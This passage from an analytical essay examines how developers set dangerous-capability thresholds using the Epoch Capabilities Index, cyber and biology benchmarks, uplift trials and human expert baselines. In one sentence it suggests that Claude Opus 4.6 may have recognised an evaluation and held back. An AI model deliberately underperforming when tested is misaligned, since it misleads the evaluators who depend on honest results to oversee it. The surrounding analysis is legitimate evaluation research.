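So far, the threshold and the models have involved the same kind of ability. The index assumes that one number describes a model's performance on everything, from geography to programming. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but find it a useful approximation. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curves explain an average of 81% of the variation between models.

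Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, where models guess where photographs were taken, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. They also cite a separate analysis of nearly the same data, which found a second dimension that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. The analyst called it "Claudiness".

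Hacking depends heavily on code, so if the pattern on SWE-bench Verified carries over, a general index value would understate the hacking ability of a Claude model and overstate that of a model whose strengths lie in images. Models with similar index values can score very differently on a single benchmark. In Epoch's late-2025 table, Falcon-180B and Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) both have index values of about 114, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Falcon-180B scored 54% and Qwen2.5-Coder, a specialised coding model, scored 84%. Epoch warns on its page about the index that highly specialised models may receive low values even if they are very capable in their own field.

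A model's general ability partly predicts its specific skills. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

How far to trust the index as a guide to a dangerous skill depends on why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* offers two explanations. Models may have a deeper general ability that improves all their scores at once. Alternatively, companies may improve each field separately, for example by buying training data for it, and make sure that every release is better in all of them. In the second case, if a company trained heavily on hacking, or kept hacking material out of its training data, the index would no longer indicate how dangerous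 its model was at hacking.

The general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI built a separate index for hacking, the Cyber ECI. *Domain-specific ECI* describes how this index adds 34 cybersecurity tests and estimates each model's ability from its hacking scores alone. Its scale is comparable to that of the general index, so a model with a Cyber ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on hacking tests as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

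In June 2026, Epoch AI used an early version of this index to estimate that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in hacking ability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Several older hacking tests had not clearly separated it from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because both models scored close to the maximum. A hacking threshold belongs on a scale like this one because a jump in hacking ability might barely show on the general index. However, Epoch scales the Cyber ECI to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so it cannot show whether hacking has improved faster than other skills over the long run.

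### Whether the intervals matter

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This depends on the choice of success curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a curve that rises in a straight line from 0% to 100%, which fitted the data about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores against 86.4% for the S-shaped curve. On the S-shaped curve, going from 75% to 95% takes 1.7 times as much extra ability as going from 50% to 75%, but on the straight line it takes 0.8 times as much. The data don't show which curve is right, so there is no natural sense in which two 10-point gaps are equal.

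A defender of index thresholds can reply that to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, a developer only has to know which of two numbers is larger, and stretching the scale doesn't change that. If Epoch squared every value on the index, GPT-5 would still be below the 75% threshold on WeirdML and a model at 175 would still be above it.

This reply works when models have already scored above and below the required score, because their results then place the threshold between them. It is weaker when the threshold lies beyond anything models have achieved, because the assumed curve then determines its position. The S-shaped curve puts a 95% score on WeirdML at 182, while a straight line with the same difficulty and the same steepness in the middle puts it at 168. A model at 175 would be below the first threshold and above the second. A full refit with straight lines would move the models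 too, but it would not necessarily restore the original order.

The reply also depends on models ranking in the same order on the index and on the threshold tasks. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, is a counterexample from the late-2025 table. OpenAI's o4-mini, with an index value of 141.9, scored 19%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 146.2, scored 10%. If 15% on FrontierMath had been a danger threshold, o4-mini would have crossed it before Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite its lower index value. This seems a more serious problem for index thresholds than the arbitrary intervals, which mainly undermine statements about distance, such as a promise to stay 5 points below the limit.

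### A trigger for closer testing

These errors are easier to accept if crossing the threshold only leads to more tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposes such a threshold in *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers whose models are well behind the best. Under this policy, a developer can rely on cheap tests as long as its model is below a General Capability Threshold, is below a set of Pre-Hazard Thresholds, and has no special training on chemical or biological data.

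The General Capability Threshold is a list of scores on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The template leaves the numbers blank but recommends setting them conservatively below the best results of early 2024. The Pre-Hazard Thresholds are a similar list for inexpensive tests of biology, hacking and AI research, with scores well below those of human experts. If a model reaches any score on either list, the developer notifies its chief executive and an outside auditor and begins intensive tests for dangerous capabilities. The developer repeats these tests at least every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times the effective computing power of the last one tested.

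A developer could replace the first list with one index value. The strongest models of early 2024 in Epoch's late-2025 table, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, have values of 126.7 and 127.6, so a trigger at 125 would follow METR's advice to stay below them. The trigger would keep working as old benchmarks became too easy and would cover models that had never taken the listed tests. An error of a few points would matter little, because a false alarm would usually just lead to an unnecessary round of testing.

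However, the single value would be less sensitive to specialised models. With METR's list, an exceptional programming score is enough to trigger the tests even if the model is weak at everything else, whereas the index would average that score with the weaker ones. A developer that switched to the index would therefore rely more on the Pre-Hazard Thresholds, which test the dangerous fields directly.

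METR also allows a developer to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability by comparing its general abilities with those of a model that has already been fully tested. The FrontierMath results show how this argument can fail. Because o4-mini was weaker overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a developer would have inferred from Gemini's score that o4-mini would score at most 10%, but it scored almost twice that.

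## Biology question tests and their expert scores

Developers often judge whether a model knows enough biology to be dangerous by testing whether it answers difficult questions at least as well as specialists. The specialists' average score then becomes the required success rate, which the conversion formula turns into a point on the ability scale.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Each describes an experiment, usually with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio, which works on pandemic prevention, built the test and describes the process in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. It recruited virologists, many of them at the annual meeting of the American Society of Virology. They had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and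 almost six years on average.

SecureBio counts 68 experts who contributed questions, while AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) gives 57. The experts wrote more than 500 questions based on their own experiments. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

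Virologists then took the test to provide a human baseline. Each answered only questions in their declared areas of expertise, and none that they had written or reviewed. SecureBio wanted to know how well people do at the methods they know best, because a virologist who is excellent at one method may never have used another. This baseline also suits a danger threshold, because someone stuck on a method would ask a specialist in it rather than a virologist picked at random.

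The experts averaged 22.1% even with internet access (Ho and Berg 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). The answer key is the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse at identifying that consensus than it had expected. It suggests that models do better because they have learned from the whole field's writings. A score on this test therefore measures how often the test-taker agrees with a small panel of specialists, not how often they would succeed in the laboratory. SecureBio also stresses that the test doesn't measure how hazardous a model is, since all the methods it covers are used daily in beneficial research.

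### From an expert average to a distance

OpenAI's o3, the best model when the test came out, scored 43.8%, compared with the expert average of 22.1%. On a logit scale with a slope of 1, o3 is 0.25 logits below the test's difficulty and the threshold "matches the expert average" is 1.26 logits below it, so o3 is about 1.0 logit above the experts. The gap would be 2.0 logits with a slope of 0.5 and 0.5 logits with a slope of 2, and the two scores aren't enough to determine the slope.

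The newest scores are much higher. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2, 2026) gives OpenAI's latest flagship model about 61%, three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra, and puts the expert baseline at 21.6%. With a slope of 1, the gap between the model and the experts has grown to 1.74 logits, and the small change in the expert figure accounts for only 0.03 of that.

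The 61% score excludes questions the model refused to answer. If those were harder than the rest, the score overstates the model's ability. The score also comes from a version of the model with some safeguards switched off, so it reflects what the model can do rather than the help an ordinary user would get. The model scored about the same on an updated version of the test that is more resistant to shortcuts, which is some evidence that it isn't relying on them.

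The answer key becomes a bigger problem as models improve. SecureBio has found a few cases where models consistently disagree with the key, and nobody can be sure that it is always right. If 10% of its answers were wrong, a perfect test-taker would score 90%. Rescaling to that maximum raises the model's score from 61% to 68% and the experts' from 21.6% to 24%, which widens the gap from 1.74 to 1.90 logits. Donoughe, the departing head of SecureBio's AI group, argues in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that tests written by experts will be unable to measure further improvement once models outperform the best experts. He recommends tasks such as predicting the results of new experiments, where the answers come from the experiments themselves.

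According to SecureBio, in February 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro became the first model to beat the median expert. A model would therefore have passed a threshold at the expert average before the test was published, but a developer could choose a higher threshold. *AI and Biological Risk*, a 2025 forecasting post, cites a survey of biology experts. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched a top-performing team of experts on the test.

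The post infers that o3 had probably reached this level because it beat 94% of individual experts. This inference is weak because members of a team can know things their teammates don't. If three experts each had an independent 22.1% chance of knowing the answer, and always recognised a correct answer when one of them had it, they would score 53% together, well above o3 but below GPT-6.2 Astra. Members of a real team would lack some of the same knowledge and reject some correct answers, so only a measured team score could show whether o3 had reached this level.

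### When people and models answer different questions

The distance of 1.0 logit between o3 and the experts is flawed because o3's 43.8% is its score on the whole test, while each expert answered only part of it. If the experts' questions were half a logit harder than the test as a whole, their score understates their ability by half a logit and the gap shrinks to 0.5, whereas questions half a logit easier would widen it to 1.5. Ordinary measurement error matters less, as a mistake of two percentage points in the expert average would change the gap by only 0.12 logits.

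Matching questions to experts' specialties also raises their scores, even if the questions are of average difficulty for everyone else, because a virologist does better on their own specialty than a single ability value would predict. If this advantage is worth half a logit, the experts who averaged 22% on matched questions would average about 15% on the whole test. The expert point belongs at 22% if the threshold concerns a specialist's advice in their own field, and at 15% if it concerns one virologist's advice on anything in virology. Developers who write "expert level" rarely specify which they mean.

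SecureBio partly fixes this problem by comparing each expert with the models on only the questions that expert answered. On these subsets, o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists, Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed 81%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed 75%. Differences in question difficulty don't affect these comparisons, so they are much better evidence that o3 was above most experts than the two averages are.

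A percentile is a rank, so it can't replace the distance in logits. Beating an expert by one question counts the same as beating them by ten. Scores on short subsets also depend partly on luck. If an expert with a true success rate of 22% answers 20 questions, their score has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so some experts will have beaten o3 by chance. The true share of experts with less ability than o3 is probably higher than 94%.

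A full calibration could recover the distances by estimating the difficulty of every question from the models' answers, then estimating each expert's ability from their answers to the questions they were given. The weak point would be the assumption that questions are equally hard for people and models, which seems doubtful for questions that require reading an image or laboratory experience.

Others have started to calibrate models' scores on biology tests. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies item response theory to these tests and finds that many tasks no longer distinguish between current models. A group of difficult tasks still does, and recent gains are concentrated in that group. SecureBio publishes a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines biology scores by the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Developers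 could also place experts' average scores on SecureBio's index.

A single biology index still hides differences within biology. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than its predecessor on virology and on a test about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge. The expert level in each of these fields would need its own point on the scale.

### Correcting for guessing

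*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents several thousand four-option questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Experts score 60.5% on the biology questions, and the best model scores 87.5%. Treated as ordinary success rates, these scores have logits of 0.43 and 1.95, a gap of 1.52.

To remove the effect of guessing, suppose that a test-taker knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest. The expected score is

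p = k + (1 − k)/4

and solving for k gives

k = (p − 0.25)/0.75

For the experts, k is 47.3%, and for the best model it is 83.3%. Their logits are −0.11 and 1.61, so the gap is 1.72. Correcting for guessing widens the gap because guessing helps the weaker test-taker more. The correction takes 13 points off the experts' score but only 4 off the model's.

The correction changes the experts' position more than it changes the gap, moving them from apparently above the test's difficulty to slightly below it. The effect is greatest near chance. A required score of 30% has a logit of −0.85 before the correction and −2.64 after it, so omitting the correction would set the threshold 1.8 logits too high on a test with slope 1. A score below 25% has no logit after the correction, because k is negative.

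This problem is much smaller in the Virology Capabilities Test. In the version that companies usually report, a question can have several correct options. If there are five options and only the exact combination counts, someone who marks them at random succeeds once in 32 attempts. Correcting for guessing would widen the gap between o3 and the experts from 1.01 logits to 1.09.

The formula treats every answer as either known or a blind guess, but people and models can often rule out an option or two. Someone who always eliminates two wrong options and then guesses will get 50%, which the formula converts to knowing a third of the answers. This partial knowledge may not be much use to a person who needs the correct answer.

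The corrected scores can be compared with scores from two other tests for which AI Frontiers gives expert averages. In both, test-takers have to find problems in laboratory protocols.

| Test | Experts | Model | Gap in logits, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2025 | 22.1% | 43.8% (o3) | 1.01 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, late 2026 | 21.6% | about 61% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 1.74 |
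| WMDP Biology, corrected | 47.3% | 83.3% (best model) | 1.72 |
| WMDP Chemistry, corrected | 24.4% | 74.5% (best model) | 2.20 |
| ProtocolQA | 79% | 78% (o3) | −0.06 |
| BioLP-bench | 38% | 34% (o4-mini) | −0.17 |

In 2025, o3 scored a full logit above the experts on one test and level with them on another. The tests have different slopes and used different groups of experts, so the two gaps are not in a common unit, but different slopes can't explain why one gap is large and the other is practically zero. "Expert level in biology" is therefore a different threshold on each test, and a policy that uses the phrase has to specify the test and the experts who took it.

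Li and colleagues designed WMDP as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to put the facts together in the right order. A WMDP threshold could therefore support a claim that a model is safe, but not that it is dangerous. Ho and Berg consider the test largely saturated and compare many of its questions to a science quiz. They find the Virology Capabilities Test considerably more informative because it targets practical knowledge that is hard to find in print.

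### Ratios that cannot be converted

Anthropic also uses a type of threshold that cannot be expressed as a point on an ability scale, a ratio of scores from an uplift trial. In such a trial, one group works on an assignment with a model's help and a control group works without it. The evaluators divide the first group's average score by the control group's. Anterola and colleagues report ratios of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had chosen a ratio of 2 in advance as a warning signal.

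Nobody can convert the 0.03 gap between a ratio of 1.97 and the threshold into a distance in ability. The conversion formula requires a task's difficulty and slope, and the trial provides neither. The trial tests people, with or without help, and the model never attempts the assignment alone. Any ability estimated from the results would describe a particular kind of person working with a particular model.

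Even if the scores were ordinary success rates, a given ratio between them would not correspond to a fixed gain in ability. On a task with slope 1, going from 10% to 20% requires a gain of 0.81 logits, from 25% to 50% requires 1.10, and from 45% to 90% requires 2.40. A group that already succeeds more than half the time can't double its score. The same ratio is therefore a stricter requirement when the participants are more skilled or the task is easier.

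Ho and Berg found a puzzling threshold in another Anthropic trial. The control group scored 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score, which would be 125%. This makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. According to *AI and Biological Risk*, Claude Opus 4 reached 2.53 times the control score in this trial. The same model was at about half of this threshold and at 91% of another, and neither figure can be used to interpret the other.

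The ratios are also imprecise. Anterola and colleagues note that they come from small samples and that Anthropic reported no confidence intervals. Evaluators later judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The difference could be due to chance, or the model may have recognised the test and held back.

The argument for ratios is that they measure what a model adds to what people could already do, which is what most biological thresholds are about. OpenAI's High level, for example, requires that a model give novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. But the ratio also depends on which tools the control group can use. If the group can use the current internet, it will do better as ordinary search tools improve, and the ratio will fall even if people with the model are as capable as before.

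To make these trials convertible, developers would need to divide the assignment into separate tasks, score each as a success or a failure, and reuse the tasks with successive models. They could then include each pair of person and model in a calibration as one test-taker, alongside people working alone. The threshold would be a gain in logits, which would not depend on how hard the tasks were if the slopes are equal.

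### Why biology has no common floor

Anterola and colleagues look for a minimum threshold that all developers could share. They propose one for hacking, where a simulated attack covers the whole operation, but find no usable equivalent for biology. They divide a biological attack into six stages and multiply the chances of success at each. The early stages depend mainly on information, but the later ones depend more on materials, equipment and practical skill, and no accepted tests measure what AI contributes to them.

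Even with good results on the early stages, the chance of completing all of them depends on the later ones. Suppose a model raises someone's chance of completing the informational stages from 50% to 90%. If their chance of completing the physical stages is 1%, the overall chance rises from 0.5% to 0.9%. If it is 20%, the overall chance rises from 10% to 18%. A question test gives the same result in both cases, although the overall chance is twenty times higher in the second. Adding questions would make the threshold point on that test more precise, but it wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about the overall chance.

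Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that Anterola and colleagues treat their base rate as effectively zero, so evaluators can't rely on records of past events as they could for other risks. Experts instead have to estimate how a hypothetical attacker would fare at each stage, and nobody can check their estimates against outcomes. Existing exercises don't provide stage-level results either. A RAND study compared attack plans that people had made with and without a language model and found no significant difference in viability, but it rated whole plans, not individual stages.

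A shared floor would need a test that current models have not saturated, that several organisations accept, and that covers every stage of the process. The Virology Capabilities Test meets the first two requirements but covers only part of the process. Anthropic's uplift trials come closest to covering every stage, but only Anthropic runs them, and outsiders can't repeat them.

Anterola and colleagues therefore only describe what a future floor might look like. It would require an uplift ratio above a limit such as 2 at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios, with the gain coming from the physical stages. It would also require expert-level performance on the virology test, but models already meet that condition, so it would not trigger anything by itself.

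Some disagree that developers should wait for such a measurement. AI Frontiers objects that some companies set thresholds so high that real virologists, who have enough skill to cause serious harm, would fall below them. This is a good argument against placing a threshold for advice above the expert average, but it doesn't show that a model with an expert's score also gives its user an expert's manual skill and laboratory. Ho and Berg agree that existing tests largely miss the physical obstacles, but they say that requiring tests of those obstacles may be too demanding. They think Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule the danger out.

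Some evaluators have begun to measure the later stages. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined a 2025 trial of novices doing real laboratory work and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. The trial therefore doesn't measure how difficult the physical work is for someone with good advice, and newer models may produce a different result. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an exploratory test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can do by itself. Scores from such simulations could be calibrated like any others, but evaluators would still have to show that the scores predict success in a real laboratory.

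Companies have so far made their decisions without a fixed score. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it described its systems as only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. As a precaution, it treated GPT-5 as High that August, while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. Yet o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than the figure of about 41% that Anterola and colleagues list for GPT-5, so no pass mark on this test would reproduce both decisions.

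## Groups of human experts placed on the Epoch scale

An expert average on a virology test shows expert level only on that test. The Epoch Capabilities Index spans dozens of benchmarks, so it could place experts at a single point across all of them, but Epoch AI fitted it only to models. A commenter on the announcement, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, pointed out that the index had no human baseline. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to supply one in two studies. The first, from March 2026, gave each group of people a single ability score. The second, from late August, gave each group four scores and found the best models ahead of experts on one and behind on another.

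### Five groups and the scores behind them

The lab collected published human scores on benchmarks in the Epoch data and sorted the people into groups. Its average humans are crowd workers or others without special training. Skilled generalists have an advanced education, but not in the subject of the test. Domain experts have or are pursuing a doctorate in the subject, or work in it. Top performers are the best individuals on record, and committees are groups whose answers researchers combined. The lab entered each group in the table of scores as if it were another model and fitted the success curves again:

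| Group | Ability | Scores behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4% |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4%, GSM8K 96.8% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 69.7% and 81.2% (two groups), MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top performer | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH 90% |

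MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, ScienceQA contains school science questions, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. MATH uses competition problems, OSWorld uses everyday computer tasks, and PRBench Finance uses questions from financial professionals' work.

Domain experts matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, and skilled generalists ranked just below Claude 3 Opus. Epoch AI's late-2025 table lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 146.2 and Claude 3 Opus at 126.7, so a threshold at "domain expert level" would be roughly 146 on the public index. GPT-5, then the strongest model in the data, had an ability of 2.81, above the domain experts and below the committee.

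The groups appear in the order anyone would expect. They do so only because the lab had removed eight of the 38 benchmarks.

### Why average people outranked experts

The eight benchmarks were ARC-AGI, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, TriviaQA, WinoGrande and VPCT, which tests the ability to predict how objects in a picture will move. Most test common sense or reasoning about simple puzzles, skills that come easily to people but have been hard for AI models. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab kept them in the fit, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts.

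This happens because the fit bases a benchmark's difficulty almost entirely on the models' scores, as there are well over a hundred models and only a handful of human groups. If most models fail a benchmark, it gets a high difficulty, however easy people find it, and anyone who does well on it gets a high ability estimate. Researchers had mostly given the benchmarks that people find easy but most models fail to average people, who did well. They had mostly given skilled generalists and experts hard science tests, on which both groups lost marks. The experts would presumably have done at least as well as average people on the easy benchmarks, but the table had almost no scores to show it.

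Converting scores from single benchmarks would place crowd workers more than 30 points above skilled generalists, who had or were pursuing doctorates in fields other than the one tested. The crowd workers scored 77% on ARC-AGI, which converts to 151.2 on the public index, just above GPT-5. The generalists scored 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, below the 35% that Epoch AI lists for Claude 2, a 2023 model with an index value of 119.9.

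This can happen even when both scores are correct. Models that do well on one of ARC-AGI and GPQA Diamond usually do well on the other, so a single ability value can't describe someone who finds ARC-AGI easy and GPQA Diamond hard.

Removing the eight benchmarks restores the expected order, but people do best relative to models on those eight, so the reduced scale places people lower relative to models than the full set would. The lab accepts this and limits its conclusions to technical and scientific skills. That approach is reasonable for a threshold about knowledge of virology, but harder to defend for one about acting alone in unfamiliar situations, where the skills tested by the removed benchmarks may well matter.

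The lab also tried to repair the full fit by filling in missing scores. Wherever average humans had scored above 90% on a benchmark, it gave skilled generalists and experts 100%. Most expert groups moved back above average humans, but the estimate of average humans' ability was still too high. The lab's explanation is that nobody has measured average humans on the hardest benchmarks, so there are no low scores to reduce the estimate.

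The rule for filling in scores probably contributed too. Average people scored 83.7% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions, so the rule added no expert score there, and experts had no chance to match that advantage. A filled-in 100% is also weak evidence, since a perfect score gives little information about how high an ability is.

### Four abilities instead of one

The lab's second study keeps all the benchmarks and gives each test-taker four abilities. Each benchmark has four loadings, which are positive numbers that state how much each ability counts towards the score. The expected score is

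p = g + (1 − g)σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where the θs are the abilities, the as are the loadings, d sets the difficulty, and g is the score that random guessing would earn. A person can now be strong on puzzles and weak on graduate science without confusing the fit.

With several abilities, a required success rate no longer gives a single threshold point. If a benchmark has no guessing, a d of 0, and loadings of 1 and 0.5 on two abilities, a score of 80% requires θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ = 1.39. Models with abilities (θ₁, θ₂) of (1.39, 0), (0.39, 2) and (0, 2.77) all meet this requirement. The threshold is therefore a line, and two models can reach it with quite different strengths. With four abilities, it is a three-dimensional surface.

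The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. This may describe real attacks poorly, since an attacker with excellent scientific knowledge still fails if they can't carry out a long plan. The lab tried a version in which a benchmark requires every ability at once, but the fitting procedure did not converge. A compromise between the two versions worked only under heavy constraints and predicted scores less well.

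Even the simpler version has very little data. The study includes nine human groups, two of them high-school students. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, an average of about six scores per test-taker. With so few scores, many combinations of abilities and loadings fit equally well, and at first repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of abilities.

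The lab's fit is Bayesian, like Epoch's current index, so the lab could build in two assumptions before looking at the scores. First, it fixed an order among people, in which a domain expert is at least as able as a skilled generalist on all four abilities, and a committee is at least as able as one of its members. Second, it assumed that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last, though the data can override this. The runs agreed on one set of abilities only when the lab made both assumptions.

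The order of the human groups is therefore an assumption of the second study, not a finding. The scores offer hardly any evidence about it, since adding the human order alone barely changed the fit's predictions of held-out scores. The evidence for more than one ability is much stronger, because the final version predicted held-out scores far better than a version with a single ability.

### Where models stood in August 2026

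The lab named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most. In six of its ten final runs, the best models compared with people as follows:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Position of the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP, GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
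| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Above average humans, below domain experts |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but with no recent models tested |

"Agentic" here describes long tasks that require many steps, rather than answering a question. The result for older question answering is weak evidence about current models, because researchers last ran the benchmarks that most clearly define this kind of question answering on models from mid-2024 or earlier, and many of those models already scored around 90%.

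For scientific knowledge, the lab estimates an 85% to 95% probability that models have passed each human group. It also reports that every model since 2023 is above all the human groups on this ability. That is hard to reconcile with the raw scores on GPQA Diamond, where the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 49% and the two groups of domain experts scored 70% and 81%. The result is possible because, under the formula, high fluid intelligence can account for the experts' scores even if their estimated scientific knowledge is low. The lab itself thinks these benchmarks mostly measure how much a test-taker can recall across a whole field, and that a high score doesn't show an ability to do science.

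The agentic result is the least certain. In the other four runs, the human groups averaged 2.71 units lower on agentic ability than in the majority of runs. That is a large gap, given that the lab considers a model's ability well estimated for its forecasts when the standard deviation is below 0.33. The best models were close to passing every human group in those four runs, but only level with skilled generalists in the majority. The same four runs placed people 0.71 units higher on fluid intelligence, which put the best models below the group of average humans.

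Both sets of runs explain the scores equally well. The four in ten does not mean a 40% probability, because the number of runs that end at a given solution depends partly on where they start. Their results differ because very few people have taken agentic benchmarks under recorded conditions. One of the few human scores is 72.4% on OSWorld, from computer science students who didn't know the software.

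### What "expert level" could mean

On the single scale, the threshold for domain-expert level is 2.54, which GPT-5 had passed by August 2025. When the four abilities are measured separately, domain-expert level has a threshold for each. A year later, models had passed the threshold for scientific knowledge but not the one for fluid intelligence. Whether they had passed the threshold for agentic capabilities depended on which runs one trusted, and nobody had tested current models on older question answering.

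If the lab's science result is right, a rule that required expert level on any one ability would have applied to every leading model for years, but requiring it on all four would have excluded every model in August 2026. A developer could avoid both outcomes by naming the ability that its threshold concerns. Advice on known biological weapons depends mostly on scientific knowledge, while a threshold for hacking without human help would need to use the agentic ability, where the position of experts is least certain.

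The choice of experts also matters on the single scale, where top performers are 1.99 units above domain experts, nearly twice the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in the original fit by Ho and colleagues. The boundary between the two groups is not firm. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad counted as a top performer in the lab's first study and as a domain expert in its second. The 89.8% score on MMLU also moved from domain experts to the best high-school students.

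### How good the human scores are

Ho and colleagues required each model to have scores on at least four benchmarks. Under that rule, the skilled generalists would have been the only human group in the first study's main fit. The lab calls the lack of data its most immediate problem, and several of the scores it has are weak.

Each MATH score comes from one person. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) reports a test in which six people each had one hour to solve 20 random problems, calculating by hand. The medallist solved 18 and missed the other two through small arithmetic errors. With only 20 problems, a 95% interval for the medallist's true success rate runs from 68% to 99%, which is more than three logits wide. The skilled generalists' 40% came from a doctoral student who didn't like mathematics. Two participants who did like it scored 70% and 75%, and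 using the 75% score instead would have raised the generalists' MATH result by 1.5 logits. The lab also compared these scores with models' results on level 5 problems, the hardest in the dataset, although the 20 problems came from all levels, so it probably overestimated both people's ability.

The top performers' 4.53 comes from two scores, the medallist's and the best player's 90% on GeoBench, which tests the ability to identify where photographs were taken. A threshold based on this value would have little to do with dangerous skills.

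The gap between experts and non-experts on GPQA Diamond comes partly from how its creators chose the questions. On the full GPQA test, experts scored 65% and skilled non-experts 34%, a gap of 1.28 logits. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the Diamond subset keeps questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The gap on that subset is 2.73 logits, but non-experts scored 21.9%, which is below chance, so their score has no logit after the correction for guessing.

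One of the committee's two scores measures agreement among experts, not performance on a test. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had professionals write finance and law questions with criteria for grading the answers. They then checked how far experts agreed on the criteria and on the grades of models' answers. The lab entered an agreement figure of 79.6% as if it were the committee's score on the finance questions. The best model scored 51% on those questions, so this entry makes the committee look 1.3 logits better than any model. The committee's other score, 35% on FrontierMath, is only 0.4 logits above GPT-5's 27%. Even that comparison favours people, because the 35% counts every problem that at least one of several teams solved, while the models had one attempt.

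The expert groups also differ in time, tools and pay. The FrontierMath teams had four and a half hours and internet access. For the biology tasks in *ABC-Bench* (2026), each expert had up to five hours per task, received $200 for each one finished, and could not use AI. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgment in planning AI experiments, first paid experts to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours. It used the best human attempt at each task as its expert baseline, whereas *ABC-Bench* used the average. If two experts each had an independent 40% chance of passing a pass-or-fail task, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Using the best attempt instead of the average would therefore raise the expert point by about one logit, even though the experts' skill was the same.

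Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of test conditions directly in *HumanVQA*, giving 153 people questions about images under four sets of conditions. Those who saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question scored 67%, and those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked scored 81%. Thirteen of 20 models scored above 67%, but only six scored above 81%. After correction for guessing between two options, the gap between the two human scores is 1.16 logits. An 80-millisecond glimpse is an extreme condition, but even with unlimited viewing time, people scored 0.43 logits higher when they saw the question before the image instead of after it.

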